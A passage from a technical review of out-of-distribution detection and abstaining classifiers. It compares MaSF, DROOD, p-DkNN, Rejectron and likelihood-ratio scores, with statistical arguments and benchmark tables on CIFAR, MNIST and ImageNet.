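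Step 3 has to work for layers with hundreds of channels. With 500 reference images, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/501. In a layer with 512 independent channels, at least one channel would reach this value for 64% of ID images, so the smallest p-value alone is weak evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of channels, which gives at least 512/501. This is more than 1, so no image could ever look unusual. Simes can still give a small value if enough channels are extreme. For example, if 60 of the 512 channels have a p-value of 1/501, it gives 512/(60 × 501), or about 0.017.

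### Why recalibration works under any dependence

Suppose MaSF's Simes values for an image at three layers are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.10. Fisher's statistic is then 13.5. If the layers were independent, its p-value would be 0.036. But suppose 7 of 99 held-out images of class 8 have a statistic of at least 13.5. The recalibrated p-value for class 8 is then (7 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.08, so the image is less unusual for that class than a p-value of 0.036 would imply.

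The ranking is valid because steps 1 to 4 use a fixed procedure to turn each image into a single number. Correlated layers inflate the statistics of some images, but they affect held-out images and new ID images of the same class in the same way. The numbers are therefore exchangeable, so the rank argument for conformal p-values applies without any assumption about the layers.

For the same reason, the earlier p-values don't have to be valid. MaSF computes its channel p-values from the network's own training images, which makes new images look somewhat too strange. The held-out images are also new to the network, so their statistics shift by the same amount. MaSF also omits the usual doubling of two-sided p-values, but this adds the same constant to every image's statistic and so doesn't change the ranks.

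Haroush and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using 800 held-out images per class for the final ranking and 200 others as test inputs. The test inputs' p-values were close to uniform, as the theory predicts.

Dependence between layers reduces the test's power even after recalibration. The cut-off that 5% of ID inputs exceed on Fisher's statistic is 15.5 for four independent layers but 24.0 for four identical ones, so an OOD input must look much stranger before the classifier rejects it. Haroush and colleagues think this is why MaSF does worse on DenseNets, whose layers are more strongly correlated. They tried grouping weakly correlated layers, applying Fisher within each group and Simes across the groups, but this improved the results only marginally.

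### Which parts of MaSF matter

Haroush and colleagues tested the choice of reductions on 18 combinations of network and OOD dataset. They used networks from an existing benchmark, a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN, and tested each network on three other image collections. These are the mean detection rates at 5% false rejections, with standard deviations over the 18 combinations in brackets:

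| Over layers | Over channels | Detection with the maximum in each channel | Detection with the mean in each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% (4.7) | 91.1% (8.6) |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% (4.9) | 89.8% (8.8) |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% (5.9) | 87.9% (9.5) |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% (10.7) | 80.1% (14.3) |

The clearest result is that taking the maximum within a channel beats taking the mean by 5 to 10 percentage points. With the maximum, the top three rows are within about a point of each other. The researchers picked the best of eight versions on the same benchmark they used to compare MaSF with other methods, so its 96.4% is probably slightly too high.

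For these benchmark results, they used training images in the final ranking as well, which gives up the guarantee, and then set the cut-off on ID test images. On the 12 combinations they tested both ways, this version and the valid one with held-out data both had a mean detection rate of 98.1%.

Haroush and colleagues give two possible explanations for why Simes works better than Fisher for combining channels. The evidence may be confined to a few channels, or the channels may be so correlated that Fisher's sum becomes noisy. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, mean detection fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If the evidence were in just a few channels, discarding 90% of them should have lowered detection much more.

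Using many layers made the largest difference. The best mean detection rate was 64.7% with a single layer and 96.4% with all layers. However, the researchers tried only three representations, all from the end of the network. The end of the network is therefore not enough for this benchmark, but a layer from the middle might have done better than 64.7%.

The benefit also depends on the OOD inputs. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 has to reject images from CIFAR-100, or the reverse, most early layers contribute only noise because the two datasets contain similar photographs. Haroush and colleagues tried giving the last layer a fixed share of the total weight in Fisher's sum:

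| Weight of the last layer | Mean detection, 18 benchmark combinations | Mean detection, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.7% | 17.3% |
| 10% | 96.8% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 94.2% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 72.2% | 23.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 46.8% | 27.6% |

A weight of 10% works well on the main benchmark, but no weight brings MaSF up to the level of softmax confidence on the similar datasets. Detection collapses at a weight of 50% partly because of tied scores. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, detection fell to 0% on all three OOD datasets, although AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 0.90. There were too few reference images per class to tell extreme values apart at the last layer, so ID and OOD inputs shared the most extreme score. No cut-off could then reject the OOD inputs without also rejecting more than 5% of the ID ones.

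### Keeping the scores separate

A recalibrated combination has the right false rejection rate but can still have almost no power. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two scores that are independent standard normal variables for ID inputs. Suppose one kind of OOD input raises the first score by 1 on average and lowers the second by 1. The sum of the scores has the same distribution for these inputs as for ID inputs, so a test on the sum at α = 0.05 detects only 5% of them.

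Testing the scores separately and combining the p-values with Simes detects about 17%. But when both scores rise by 1, the sum detects about 41% and Simes about 32%. One can't say which test is better without knowing which OOD inputs to expect, but Simes avoids the complete failure. Fisher is also less vulnerable than a raw sum, because a layer that looks unusually normal can contribute at most 2 less than its average to Fisher's statistic.

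The method of Magesh and colleagues computes a conformal p-value for each of K scores, sorts them, and compares the i-th smallest with a threshold based on iα/K. The classifier abstains if any p-value is at or below its threshold. This is the Simes test with adjusted thresholds. The scores can come from different layers or different detectors, which is useful because no single score was consistently good across their OOD datasets.

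The adjustment is needed because the p-values all describe the same input. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works with conformal p-values for many independent inputs with one score each. Here, one input has many scores, and the kind of positive dependence the proof requires is not guaranteed. Magesh and colleagues instead prove a limit on false rejections that allows any dependence between the scores.

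Their limit also holds for the particular calibration set in use, whereas MaSF's holds only on average over calibration sets. They rightly present this as an advantage, but MaSF can easily be given the same kind of guarantee. Its final output for a class is a single conformal p-value, so the upward adjustment of Bates and colleagues can be applied to it, though it loses some power. Haroush and colleagues mention this option themselves.

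### Reducing each layer before combining

*DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy, 2025) proposes DROOD, which keeps MaSF's overall structure but summarises each layer differently. DROOD starts with the same channel maxima and two-sided p-values. It then estimates how likely each channel's p-value is for each class and adds the logarithms of these likelihoods over the channels. This reduces a layer with hundreds of channels to one number per class, or ten numbers for CIFAR-10.

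DROOD then measures the mean distance from this short vector to its five nearest training vectors, and ranks that distance among the same distances for validation images to get a p-value for the layer. It multiplies the p-values from all the layers and abstains if the product is below a cut-off. Kibinda-Moukengue and colleagues justify the product by assuming, incorrectly, that the layers are independent. As in JTLA, the false rejection rate depends on the cut-off, which DROOD sets using the validation images.

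They compared DROOD with their own runs of MaSF on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer, a type of network without convolutional channels. These are the shares of OOD images that passed at 95% coverage:

| Network | CIFAR-100 images, MaSF | CIFAR-100 images, DROOD | Mean of four OOD sets, MaSF | Mean of four OOD sets, DROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 20.3% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
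| DenseNet | 42.8% | 25.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Vision transformer | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DROOD's advantage comes almost entirely from the CIFAR-100 images, because both methods reject nearly everything in the other three sets. But the MaSF figures for CIFAR-100 are surprisingly good. Haroush and colleagues used the same ResNet architecture and the same pair of datasets, and at least 58% of CIFAR-100 images passed at every weight they tried for the last layer, compared with 20.3% here. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Until someone reproduces these results, they support the claim that DROOD improves on MaSF in one experimental set-up more strongly than the claim that either method can reliably separate such similar datasets.

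## What the Neyman-Pearson framing adds

Whether Simes or Fisher detects more OOD inputs depends on how those inputs differ from ID ones. The same is true of other tests, and the lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 explains why. It identifies the best test against one known OOD distribution, and a different distribution usually calls for a different test. Dziedzic and colleagues base the theory behind p-DkNN on a later extension of this work, which caps the rate of a classifier's most dangerous error. For them that error is false acceptance, and its rate is difficult to cap without examples of OOD inputs.

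### The best test against a known alternative

Suppose a score x has density p_ID(x) on ID inputs and p_OOD(x) on OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a test that rejects when the likelihood ratio L(x) is above some cut-off c has the highest power of all tests with the same false rejection rate. If another test has the same false rejection rate, the inputs that only the ratio test rejects have the same total ID probability as those that only the other test rejects. L is above c for the first group and at most c for the second, so the first group has at least as much OOD probability.

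For example, let ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD scores one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then

L(x) = exp(2x − 2)

which increases with x, so the best test rejects high scores. A cut-off of 1.645 gives 5% false rejections and detects 64% of OOD inputs. If the OOD scores have a mean of −2 instead, this test detects almost none of them:

| Test | False rejections | Detected if the OOD mean is 2 | Detected if the OOD mean is −2 |
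|---|---|---|---|
| Reject above 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 0.01% |
| Reject below −1.645 | 5% | 0.01% | 64% |
| Reject outside ±1.96 | 5% | 52% | 52% |

The two-sided test in the last row works against both kinds of OOD input but isn't the best test against either. MaSF makes the same compromise by treating both strong and weak channel responses as evidence that an input is OOD.

The exact OOD mean doesn't matter as long as it is above 0, because the ratio then always increases with x. So in this example, knowing the direction in which OOD scores differ is enough. With thousands of activations, there are far more possible directions.

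Every bounded score s(x) is optimal against some OOD distribution. Multiplying the ID density by exp(s(x)) and normalising gives an OOD density for which the likelihood ratio is proportional to exp(s(x)), so a cut-off on s is the best test. A detector built only from ID data therefore amounts to a guess about what OOD inputs look like. For the k-th-neighbour distance, the guess is that they are spread evenly where ID data are sparse.

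### Capping one error

The lemma requires both densities, which are rarely known. Neyman-Pearson classification, which Clayton Scott and Robert Nowak developed in a 2005 paper, uses labelled examples of both groups instead. It searches a family of classifiers for the one that makes the fewest errors of one kind while keeping the other kind below a cap, with a little slack for sampling error.

Ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors, where the weights are the shares of ID and OOD inputs. The result can be dangerous when OOD inputs are rare. These are the best cut-offs for the example above, with an OOD mean of 2, under four different aims:

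| Aim | Cut-off | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors, half the inputs OOD | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Fewest errors, 1% of the inputs OOD | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| At most 5% false rejections | 1.645 | 5% | 36% |
| At most 5% false acceptances | 0.355 | 36% | 5% |

In the second row, the classifier makes few errors overall because it accepts nearly everything. Dziedzic and colleagues give the example of a tumour classifier, where calling a malignant tumour benign is much worse than the reverse. Capping the rate of the worse error reflects that priority and doesn't require knowing how common malignant tumours are.

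The Neyman-Pearson approach gives a better reason for choosing one cut-off over another. It doesn't lead to a better score here, because all four rows use the same likelihood ratio and differ only in the cut-off.

### p-DkNN's optimisation problem

Dziedzic and colleagues divide p-DkNN's decision into a selection step, which accepts an input or abstains, and a classification step, which labels the accepted inputs. For simplicity they assume two classes, 0 and 1. Let n be the number of inputs and A the set of accepted ones. For class c, let p_c(x) be the list of p-values at the different layers and e_c(x) the list of effect sizes. The layers have weights w that add up to 1. Put partly into words, the five equations are:

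1. Minimise ω × (ID inputs rejected) / n + (1 − ω) × (wrong labels in A) / |A|
2. subject to (OOD inputs accepted) / n < α + ε
3. and (inputs in A of class 0 but labelled 1) / |A| < α + ε
4. where the classifier accepts x if w·p_0(x) < α + ε or w·p_1(x) < α + ε
5. and labels it with the class c that has the largest w·e_c(x).

Here w·p_0(x) is the weighted average of the p-values for class 0, and ε is the slack. The objective in the first line balances false rejections against wrong labels, and the second line caps false acceptances. The fourth line reflects p-DkNN's reversed null hypothesis.

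As printed, the problem minimises over ω as well as w. This can't be intended, because the minimum would put all the weight on whichever of the two terms is smaller. The text also calls ω a hyperparameter, so presumably the user fixes it in advance.

The cap in the second line has a more serious flaw. The capped fraction divides by all n inputs, whereas Neyman-Pearson classification would divide by the number of OOD inputs. If 10 of 1,000 images are letters and a classifier accepts every image, the fraction is 1%, which meets a cap of 5% even though the false acceptance rate is 100%. The formula therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are, a dependence the framework was supposed to remove.

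The Neyman-Pearson problem also uses the same α for the caps and for the p-values, but a cut-off on p-values from t-tests doesn't enforce a cap on false acceptances. With a p-value cut-off of 0.0019 on MNIST, p-DkNN still accepted 18% of notMNIST letters.

Dziedzic and colleagues don't solve this optimisation problem in their experiments. They chose p-DkNN's cut-offs to match the other methods' ID pass rates, so they held the rate of false rejections fixed and then measured false acceptances. Their choice of layer weights was guided by earlier research, which found that the classes are well separated only in the last layer. That layer received 94% of the weight on MNIST and 70% to 81% on the other three datasets in their main comparison, so p-DkNN's evidence there came mostly from one layer.

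### A cap without OOD examples

Checking the second constraint requires counting how many known OOD inputs are accepted. p-DkNN's validation set contains only ID inputs, so it can be used to estimate false rejections but not false acceptances.

Suppose a classifier accepts each input x with probability a(x), and we want it to accept at most 5% of OOD inputs whatever the OOD distribution is. That distribution could put all its probability on a single input, so a(x) has to be at most 5% for every x. The classifier then accepts at most 5% of ID inputs too, however much ID data it was trained on, so it does no better than abstaining at random 95% of the time.

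When the OOD distribution is known, the achievable coverage depends on how much that distribution differs from the ID distribution. In the normal example with an OOD mean of 2, a 5% cap on false acceptances allows at most 64% coverage. If the OOD mean is 0.5, the same cap allows at most 13%.

Dziedzic and colleagues reply that p-DkNN does not need explicit OOD labels because the distance measure, the neighbours, the tests and the way of combining them implicitly determine which inputs the classifier should accept. If this means that an input is OOD whenever p-DkNN rejects it, the cap holds by definition, as it would for any other method if OOD were defined by that method's rejections. We could then learn nothing from the cap about how p-DkNN handles letters, which are OOD for a digit classifier however close they are to the 8s.

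These choices can be read more charitably as reflecting an assumption about OOD inputs, as every score does. That is reasonable, but the cap then holds only if the assumption is right, and checking that requires OOD examples.

With a sample of OOD inputs, the rank argument can also cap the chance that the classifier labels an OOD input. Suppose we have 99 letters that are exchangeable with the letters the classifier will meet, and it answers only if at most four of them have a nonconformity score at least as low as the new image's. A new letter then has at most a 5% chance of getting a label. This is a conformal test of the null hypothesis that the image is a letter, and it makes abstention the default, as Dziedzic and colleagues want. The guarantee covers only letters of the kind in the sample, and the classifier may have to reject many digits to meet it.

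### When OOD detection is learnable

The difficulty remains even without a particular cap to guarantee. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. They consider a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, and call OOD detection learnable over that collection if a single algorithm approaches the best classifier in its family as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

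If the collection contains every possible pair, OOD detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all classifiers in the family accept the same inputs. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs can be either ID or OOD. For example, in the table above, the cut-off with the fewest errors is 1.00 when half the inputs are OOD and 3.30 when 1% are, but ID examples contain no information about the share of inputs that are OOD.

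AUROC does not depend on the share of OOD inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. In the normal example, the best score against an OOD mean of 2 has an AUROC of 0.92, and so does the best score against a mean of −2. A single score's average AUROC over the two cases equals its AUROC against an equal mixture of them, which is at most 0.86. The ID data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that uses only those data can't approach 0.92 in both.

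Learning can fail even without overlap. A family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that it can divide into two groups in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is normally enough for supervised learning, but one of their theorems shows that it is not enough here if the family can accept infinitely many inputs and can also reject any given one. Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be a rare ID input or an OOD one.

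For fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are about 10^1888 possible images of MNIST's size with 256 shades of grey. When there is one known class, the family of networks must also contain almost every possible way of dividing those images into ID and OOD.

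The positive results require limits on what can be OOD. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, one classifier can be nearly optimal on both ID inputs and every allowed OOD distribution. Fang and colleagues suggest that this condition is realistic for images that clearly differ from the ID images in both content and style. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

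These theorems rule out the general guarantee that a cap on false acceptances seems to provide when the OOD inputs are unspecified. They concern the worst case over a whole collection, so they don't imply that a digit classifier will fail to detect letters. Conformal limits on false rejections still hold.

### Learning from unlabelled test inputs

One way around these limits is to let the algorithm see the test inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define a setting called PQ-learning, where P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

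(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it accepts and mislabels) ≤ ε

for any P and Q. It can't satisfy this by rejecting everything, because the first term would then be 100%. Rejecting all of Q is allowed, which is sensible when Q has nothing in common with P.

An example shows why unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose the correct label is 1 inside some interval of the number line and 0 outside it, and all the training examples have label 0. A small interval of 1s could lie in any gap between them. Without test inputs, the learner must either reject nearly all the gaps, and therefore nearly all new inputs from P, or risk that Q lies entirely in the interval of 1s. With test inputs, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than k test inputs and label everything else 0. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors on the test inputs.

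Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this idea in an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

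The algorithm assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family and is the same for P and Q. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs and the algorithm had not rejected them, the true rule would qualify in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new inputs from P. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

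With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of P and mislabels at most 2ε* of Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the family. With d = 10 and a million examples from each distribution, ε* is about 3.4%. With 60,000 examples, the size of MNIST's training set, ε* is below 100% only if d is below about 640. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights, so the bound is useless even for a small digit network. The slow improvement with n is also not just a weakness of the proof. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for some families, no learner can improve faster than √(d/n).

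PQ-learning also counts wrong labels as errors, rather than false acceptances. If the classifier correctly labels a 7 in a new typeface, PQ-learning counts no error, even though the image is OOD. A letter doesn't fit the setting as well because it has no correct digit label. A second algorithm, URejectron, doesn't use the labels and looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simple version on a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters. When the test inputs also included capitals, most of the rejected inputs were capitals.

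The p-DkNN paper lists among its contributions a demonstration that p-DkNN is a PQ-learner. But it shows only that the objective in the first line of the optimisation problem, with ω = 1/2, is "similar" to the loss of a PQ-learner. A PQ-learner must also achieve a low loss for every P and Q, and the paper contains no theorem or proof that p-DkNN does.

p-DkNN and PQ-learning also define the loss differently. p-DkNN's objective divides the number of wrong labels by the number of accepted inputs, while PQ-learning divides it by the total number of inputs from Q. If a classifier accepts one of 1,000 inputs from Q and mislabels it, the loss is 100% for p-DkNN and 0.1% for PQ-learning.

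The interval example gives a stronger reason to reject the claim that p-DkNN is a PQ-learner. p-DkNN sets its acceptance rule without using unlabelled test inputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that without such inputs even intervals cannot be learned in this setting. p-DkNN could be a PQ-learner only for some more restricted family, which the paper does not identify.

### Comparing correct and wrong predictions

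Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the lemma to a different pair of hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that the network's label is correct, and the alternative is that it is wrong. Labelled data supply examples of both, so one can estimate the likelihood ratio without OOD inputs. If p_c and p_w are the densities of correctly and wrongly classified inputs, the best score is

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

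and the classifier abstains when s is low. At any given coverage, this minimises the error rate on accepted inputs. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | x) / P(wrong | x) = s(x) × P(correct) / P(wrong)

The last factor is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by s is the same as ranking them by the probability that their label is correct. The advice to reject the inputs whose labels are most likely to be wrong is much older than deep learning. Heng and Soh add a way to estimate the ratio from distances in the network.

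They also use the ratio to explain existing scores. Softmax confidence is optimal if it equals the probability of a correct label for every input, but that condition nearly assumes the conclusion. RLog, the gap between the two largest logits, is approximately optimal if, in addition, all classes other than the top two have negligible softmax probabilities. Neither condition is safe to assume for OOD inputs, where a network can be 92% confident in labels that are all wrong.

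Their main neighbour-based score, Δ-KNN, divides the training inputs into those that the network labels correctly and those that it doesn't. Let u be the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the correct group, and v the same distance for the wrong group. The score is

Δ-KNN = ln v − ln u

The value of ln v − ln u is 0.41 when u = 2 and v = 3, and −0.29 when u = 2 and v = 1.5. The formula follows from the nearest-neighbour estimate of density, k/(NV). The volume V is proportional to the distance raised to the power of the number of dimensions, so the logarithm of the density ratio is a multiple of ln v − ln u plus a constant. The estimate converges to the true ratio if k grows without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of the size of each group. Heng and Soh use k = 25 and average the logarithms over all k neighbours.

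Δ-MDS uses the Mahalanobis distance instead of neighbours. This distance measures how far an input is from a class mean relative to the spread of the data. The score compares the distance to the nearest mean of correctly classified inputs with the distance to the nearest mean of wrongly classified ones. The optimality proof assumes that each group follows a single normal distribution. The score instead uses a mean for every class in each group, and the nearest means in the two groups can belong to different classes, so the proof doesn't fully cover it.

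Heng and Soh also add RLog to each distance score, multiplied by a constant. They prove that the sum is optimal if the true densities are products of the densities underlying the two scores, but they don't test this assumption. If both scores were optimal for the same task, they would rank all inputs identically and adding them would not help. Any improvement from adding them is therefore evidence that at least one is not optimal.

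### Results on changed photographs and new classes

Heng and Soh mainly study covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. They use ImageNet photographs and six changed versions, each mixed with ordinary ImageNet images. Three of the changed versions cover all 1,000 classes: newly collected photographs, sketches, and corrupted images. The other three cover only some of the classes. Their measure, AURC, is the error rate on accepted inputs averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. CLIP learns by matching images with captions, while EVA and ResNet-50 are ordinary classifiers. These are averages over the four test sets that cover all 1,000 classes, including ImageNet itself:

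| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 11.5% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Distance to k-th neighbour | 13.1% | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| RLog | 7.4% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Δ-KNN | 7.3% | 4.3% | 25.3% |
| Δ-MDS | 7.8% | 4.2% | 21.1% |
| Δ-KNN with RLog | 6.4% | 4.0% | 16.0% |
| Δ-MDS with RLog | 6.5% | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Dividing the neighbours into correct and wrong groups helps with every network, and for CLIP it nearly halves the error. But RLog alone, which uses no neighbours, provides about four-fifths of the best combination's gain over softmax confidence for CLIP and EVA. For ResNet-50, Δ-KNN and Δ-MDS are worse than softmax confidence, and the best combination lowers the average by only 0.7 percentage points. Softmax confidence also beats every new score for that network on the sketches.

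The choice of network matters more than the choice among the better scores. Heng and Soh compare EVA's 3.9% with 5.0% for CLIP, but the CLIP figure is an average over all seven test sets. The comparable CLIP figure is 6.4%, so EVA's advantage is larger than they claim.

The gains were slight on Amazon product reviews, which they classified with a small language model. Under covariate shift, the AURC was 13.9% for softmax confidence and 13.6% for the best combination.

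The theory gives a reason to expect some transfer to changed images. Heng and Soh write that p_c and p_w account for distribution shifts automatically, but this is true only of the densities at test time, and they estimate the ratio from ordinary training images. The ranking stays optimal if the classifier is as likely as before to be right about inputs with the same representation. This is plausible for a mild change of style, though the representations of sketches may lie where there are few training images to learn from. It is false for new classes, because every label is wrong for an input from a new class, even if its representation used to indicate a correct label.

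Heng and Soh nevertheless found improvements when they added images from outside ImageNet's classes. Averaged over four such datasets, CLIP's AURC was 11.6% with softmax confidence, 9.1% with Δ-KNN and 8.3% with Δ-KNN plus RLog. EVA's was 8.2% with softmax confidence, 5.7% with Δ-MDS and 6.6% with the plain distance to the k-th neighbour. Distances seem more useful for finding new classes than for finding mistakes on familiar ones.

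Δ-KNN could still miss some of the OOD inputs that a plain distance would catch. An input about equally far from the correct and wrong groups scores near 0 no matter how far away it is, so it can rank above a familiar image that lies close to past mistakes. p-DkNN's t-tests lose the same information about nearness.

The method also needs enough mistakes to learn from. A digit network with an error rate of 1.69% makes only 169 mistakes on 10,000 held-out images, and often fewer on its training data. For CLIP on ordinary ImageNet images, Δ-KNN with RLog had an AURC of 4.0% with all the labelled images and 4.6% with 1% of them. With 0.1%, or roughly one image per class, it did no better than RLog alone, at 4.8%.

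## How much accuracy and coverage the methods keep

A classifier that abstains withholds some correct labels to avoid some wrong ones. Dziedzic and colleagues measured this trade-off for softmax confidence, DkNN and p-DkNN on MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On each dataset, they set each method's cut-off so that nearly the same share of ID test images passed under all three methods, about 96% for MNIST and 89% to 91% for the others.

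p-DkNN's selective accuracy was 99.8% on MNIST, 94.6% on FashionMNIST, 94.4% on SVHN and 97.0% on GTSRB. When it labelled every image, its accuracy was 99.1%, 90.7%, 90.1% and 91.4%. On MNIST it rejected about 440 of the 10,000 test digits, but only about 70 of them would have received a wrong label. On each of the other datasets, about half of the rejections prevented an error, because the classifiers make far more errors there.

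The other two methods had similar selective accuracies, except on GTSRB, where softmax confidence reached only 92.8% and DkNN 97.9%. The network's accuracy without abstention is also 92.8%. If both 92.8% figures are right, the network's confidence on traffic signs is unrelated to whether its labels are correct. A cut-off on confidence raised accuracy on all the other datasets, so one of the two figures may be a copying mistake.

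### False acceptances at equal coverage

With the cut-offs fixed in this way, Dziedzic and colleagues tested each network on images from two other datasets. These are the shares of OOD images that passed:

| Network trained on | OOD images | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | notMNIST letters | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
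| FashionMNIST | notMNIST letters | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| SVHN | GTSRB | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| GTSRB | SVHN | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

p-DkNN accepts the fewest OOD images in three rows, softmax confidence in three and DkNN in two. The averages are more favourable to p-DkNN, at 28% compared with 33% for DkNN and 40% for softmax confidence. But its lead over DkNN comes almost entirely from the two rows that pit digits against clothing. Over the other six, p-DkNN averages 31.3% and DkNN 31.5%.

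Pass rates vary less for both neighbour methods than for softmax confidence, which ranges from 7% to 77%. Someone who doesn't know which OOD images to expect might therefore prefer p-DkNN, whose worst pass rate is 40.5%, although a classifier that labels two in five OOD images offers little protection. The table has no error bars, and p-DkNN's small advantage over DkNN on GTSRB may just reflect its slightly lower coverage (88.8% versus 90.0%).

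Dziedzic and colleagues also rotated the test images by 45 degrees. They count a lower pass rate as better here too, but a rotated 7 is still a 7, and a correct label for it is useful. Multiplying the pass rates by the accuracies separates the two outcomes:

| Rotated images from | Softmax confidence: right / wrong | DkNN: right / wrong | p-DkNN: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33% / 7% | 35% / 9% | 37% / 7% |
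| FashionMNIST | 9% / 58% | 9% / 16% | 7% / 23% |
| SVHN | 19% / 35% | 6% / 11% | 10% / 17% |
| GTSRB | 10% / 46% | 11% / 46% | 11% / 40% |

On the rotated digits, p-DkNN gives more correct labels than softmax confidence and slightly fewer wrong ones, although softmax confidence does best by pass rate alone because it rejects the most inputs. On clothing, DkNN avoids most of the wrong labels and loses almost no correct ones. On traffic signs, all three methods give about four times as many wrong labels as right ones.

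### The version that produced these results

The algorithm used for these tables is much simpler than the seven-step one. It finds 100 neighbours in the training set instead of a separate validation set, and runs the t-tests without the ANOVA, the correction for multiple testing or the hull check. It also picks the class with the smallest p-value instead of the largest effect size. The results therefore show how well a score built from t-tests works, but not how well the full procedure works or whether it controls errors as intended.

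Dziedzic and colleagues tuned the layer weights and cut-offs separately for each dataset:

| Network trained on | Weight of the last layer | p-DkNN's cut-off | ID images rejected | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | 0.0019 | 4.4% | 18.2% and 17.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 70% | 0.025 | 9.2% | 40.5% and 16.1% |
| SVHN | 81% | 0.15 | 10.0% | 37.5% and 36.2% |
| GTSRB | 70% | 0.058 | 11.2% | 26.9% and 28.7% |

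The cut-off does not limit the rate of false acceptances, which is almost 100 times the cut-off on MNIST. The cut-offs appear in the paper's table as confidence thresholds, but they must apply to the p-value. p-DkNN's mean confidence on notMNIST letters was 93.7%, so requiring a confidence of at least 0.0019 would have rejected almost nothing.

DkNN's credibility is nearly a valid p-value for the hypothesis that an input is ID, so the share of ID images it rejects should be about equal to the cut-off or lower. It rejected 4.4% on MNIST at a cut-off of 0.05 and 9.1% on FashionMNIST at 0.11, but 10.0% on GTSRB at 0.04. With a calibration set of about 850 images, as in the original DkNN experiments, chance would typically shift the rate by less than a percentage point. The excess on GTSRB probably arose because the calibration signs differed from the test signs or because the calibration had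 a flaw.

In these experiments, p-DkNN also combines layers differently from the theory. Dziedzic and colleagues multiply each layer's p-value by its weight, average the results and then multiply by a correction factor. The weights already add up to 1, so averaging over four layers makes the result a quarter of what the valid rule would give. On MNIST, the cut-off of 0.0019 would correspond to about 0.0076 under the valid rule, which is still far below the rate of false acceptances.

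The cut-off is so low that even a layer with 2% of the weight can matter. If its p-value is 0.5 against every rival class, it adds at least 0.0025 to the final value, which is more than the MNIST cut-off. The last layer provides most of the evidence for answering, but an early layer can still force an abstention.

The simplified versions have higher coverage than the strict version, which rejected 10% of MNIST digits. The network would have labelled roughly 90% or more of those rejected digits correctly.

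### The comparison with JTLA and Trust Score

A second set of experiments compares p-DkNN with JTLA, Trust Score and DkNN, using JTLA's choice of networks and number of neighbours. The number of neighbours is the training set size raised to the power 0.4, or 82 for MNIST's 60,000 training digits. These experiments restore p-DkNN's ANOVA, correction and effect sizes, but still search the training set and omit the hull check.

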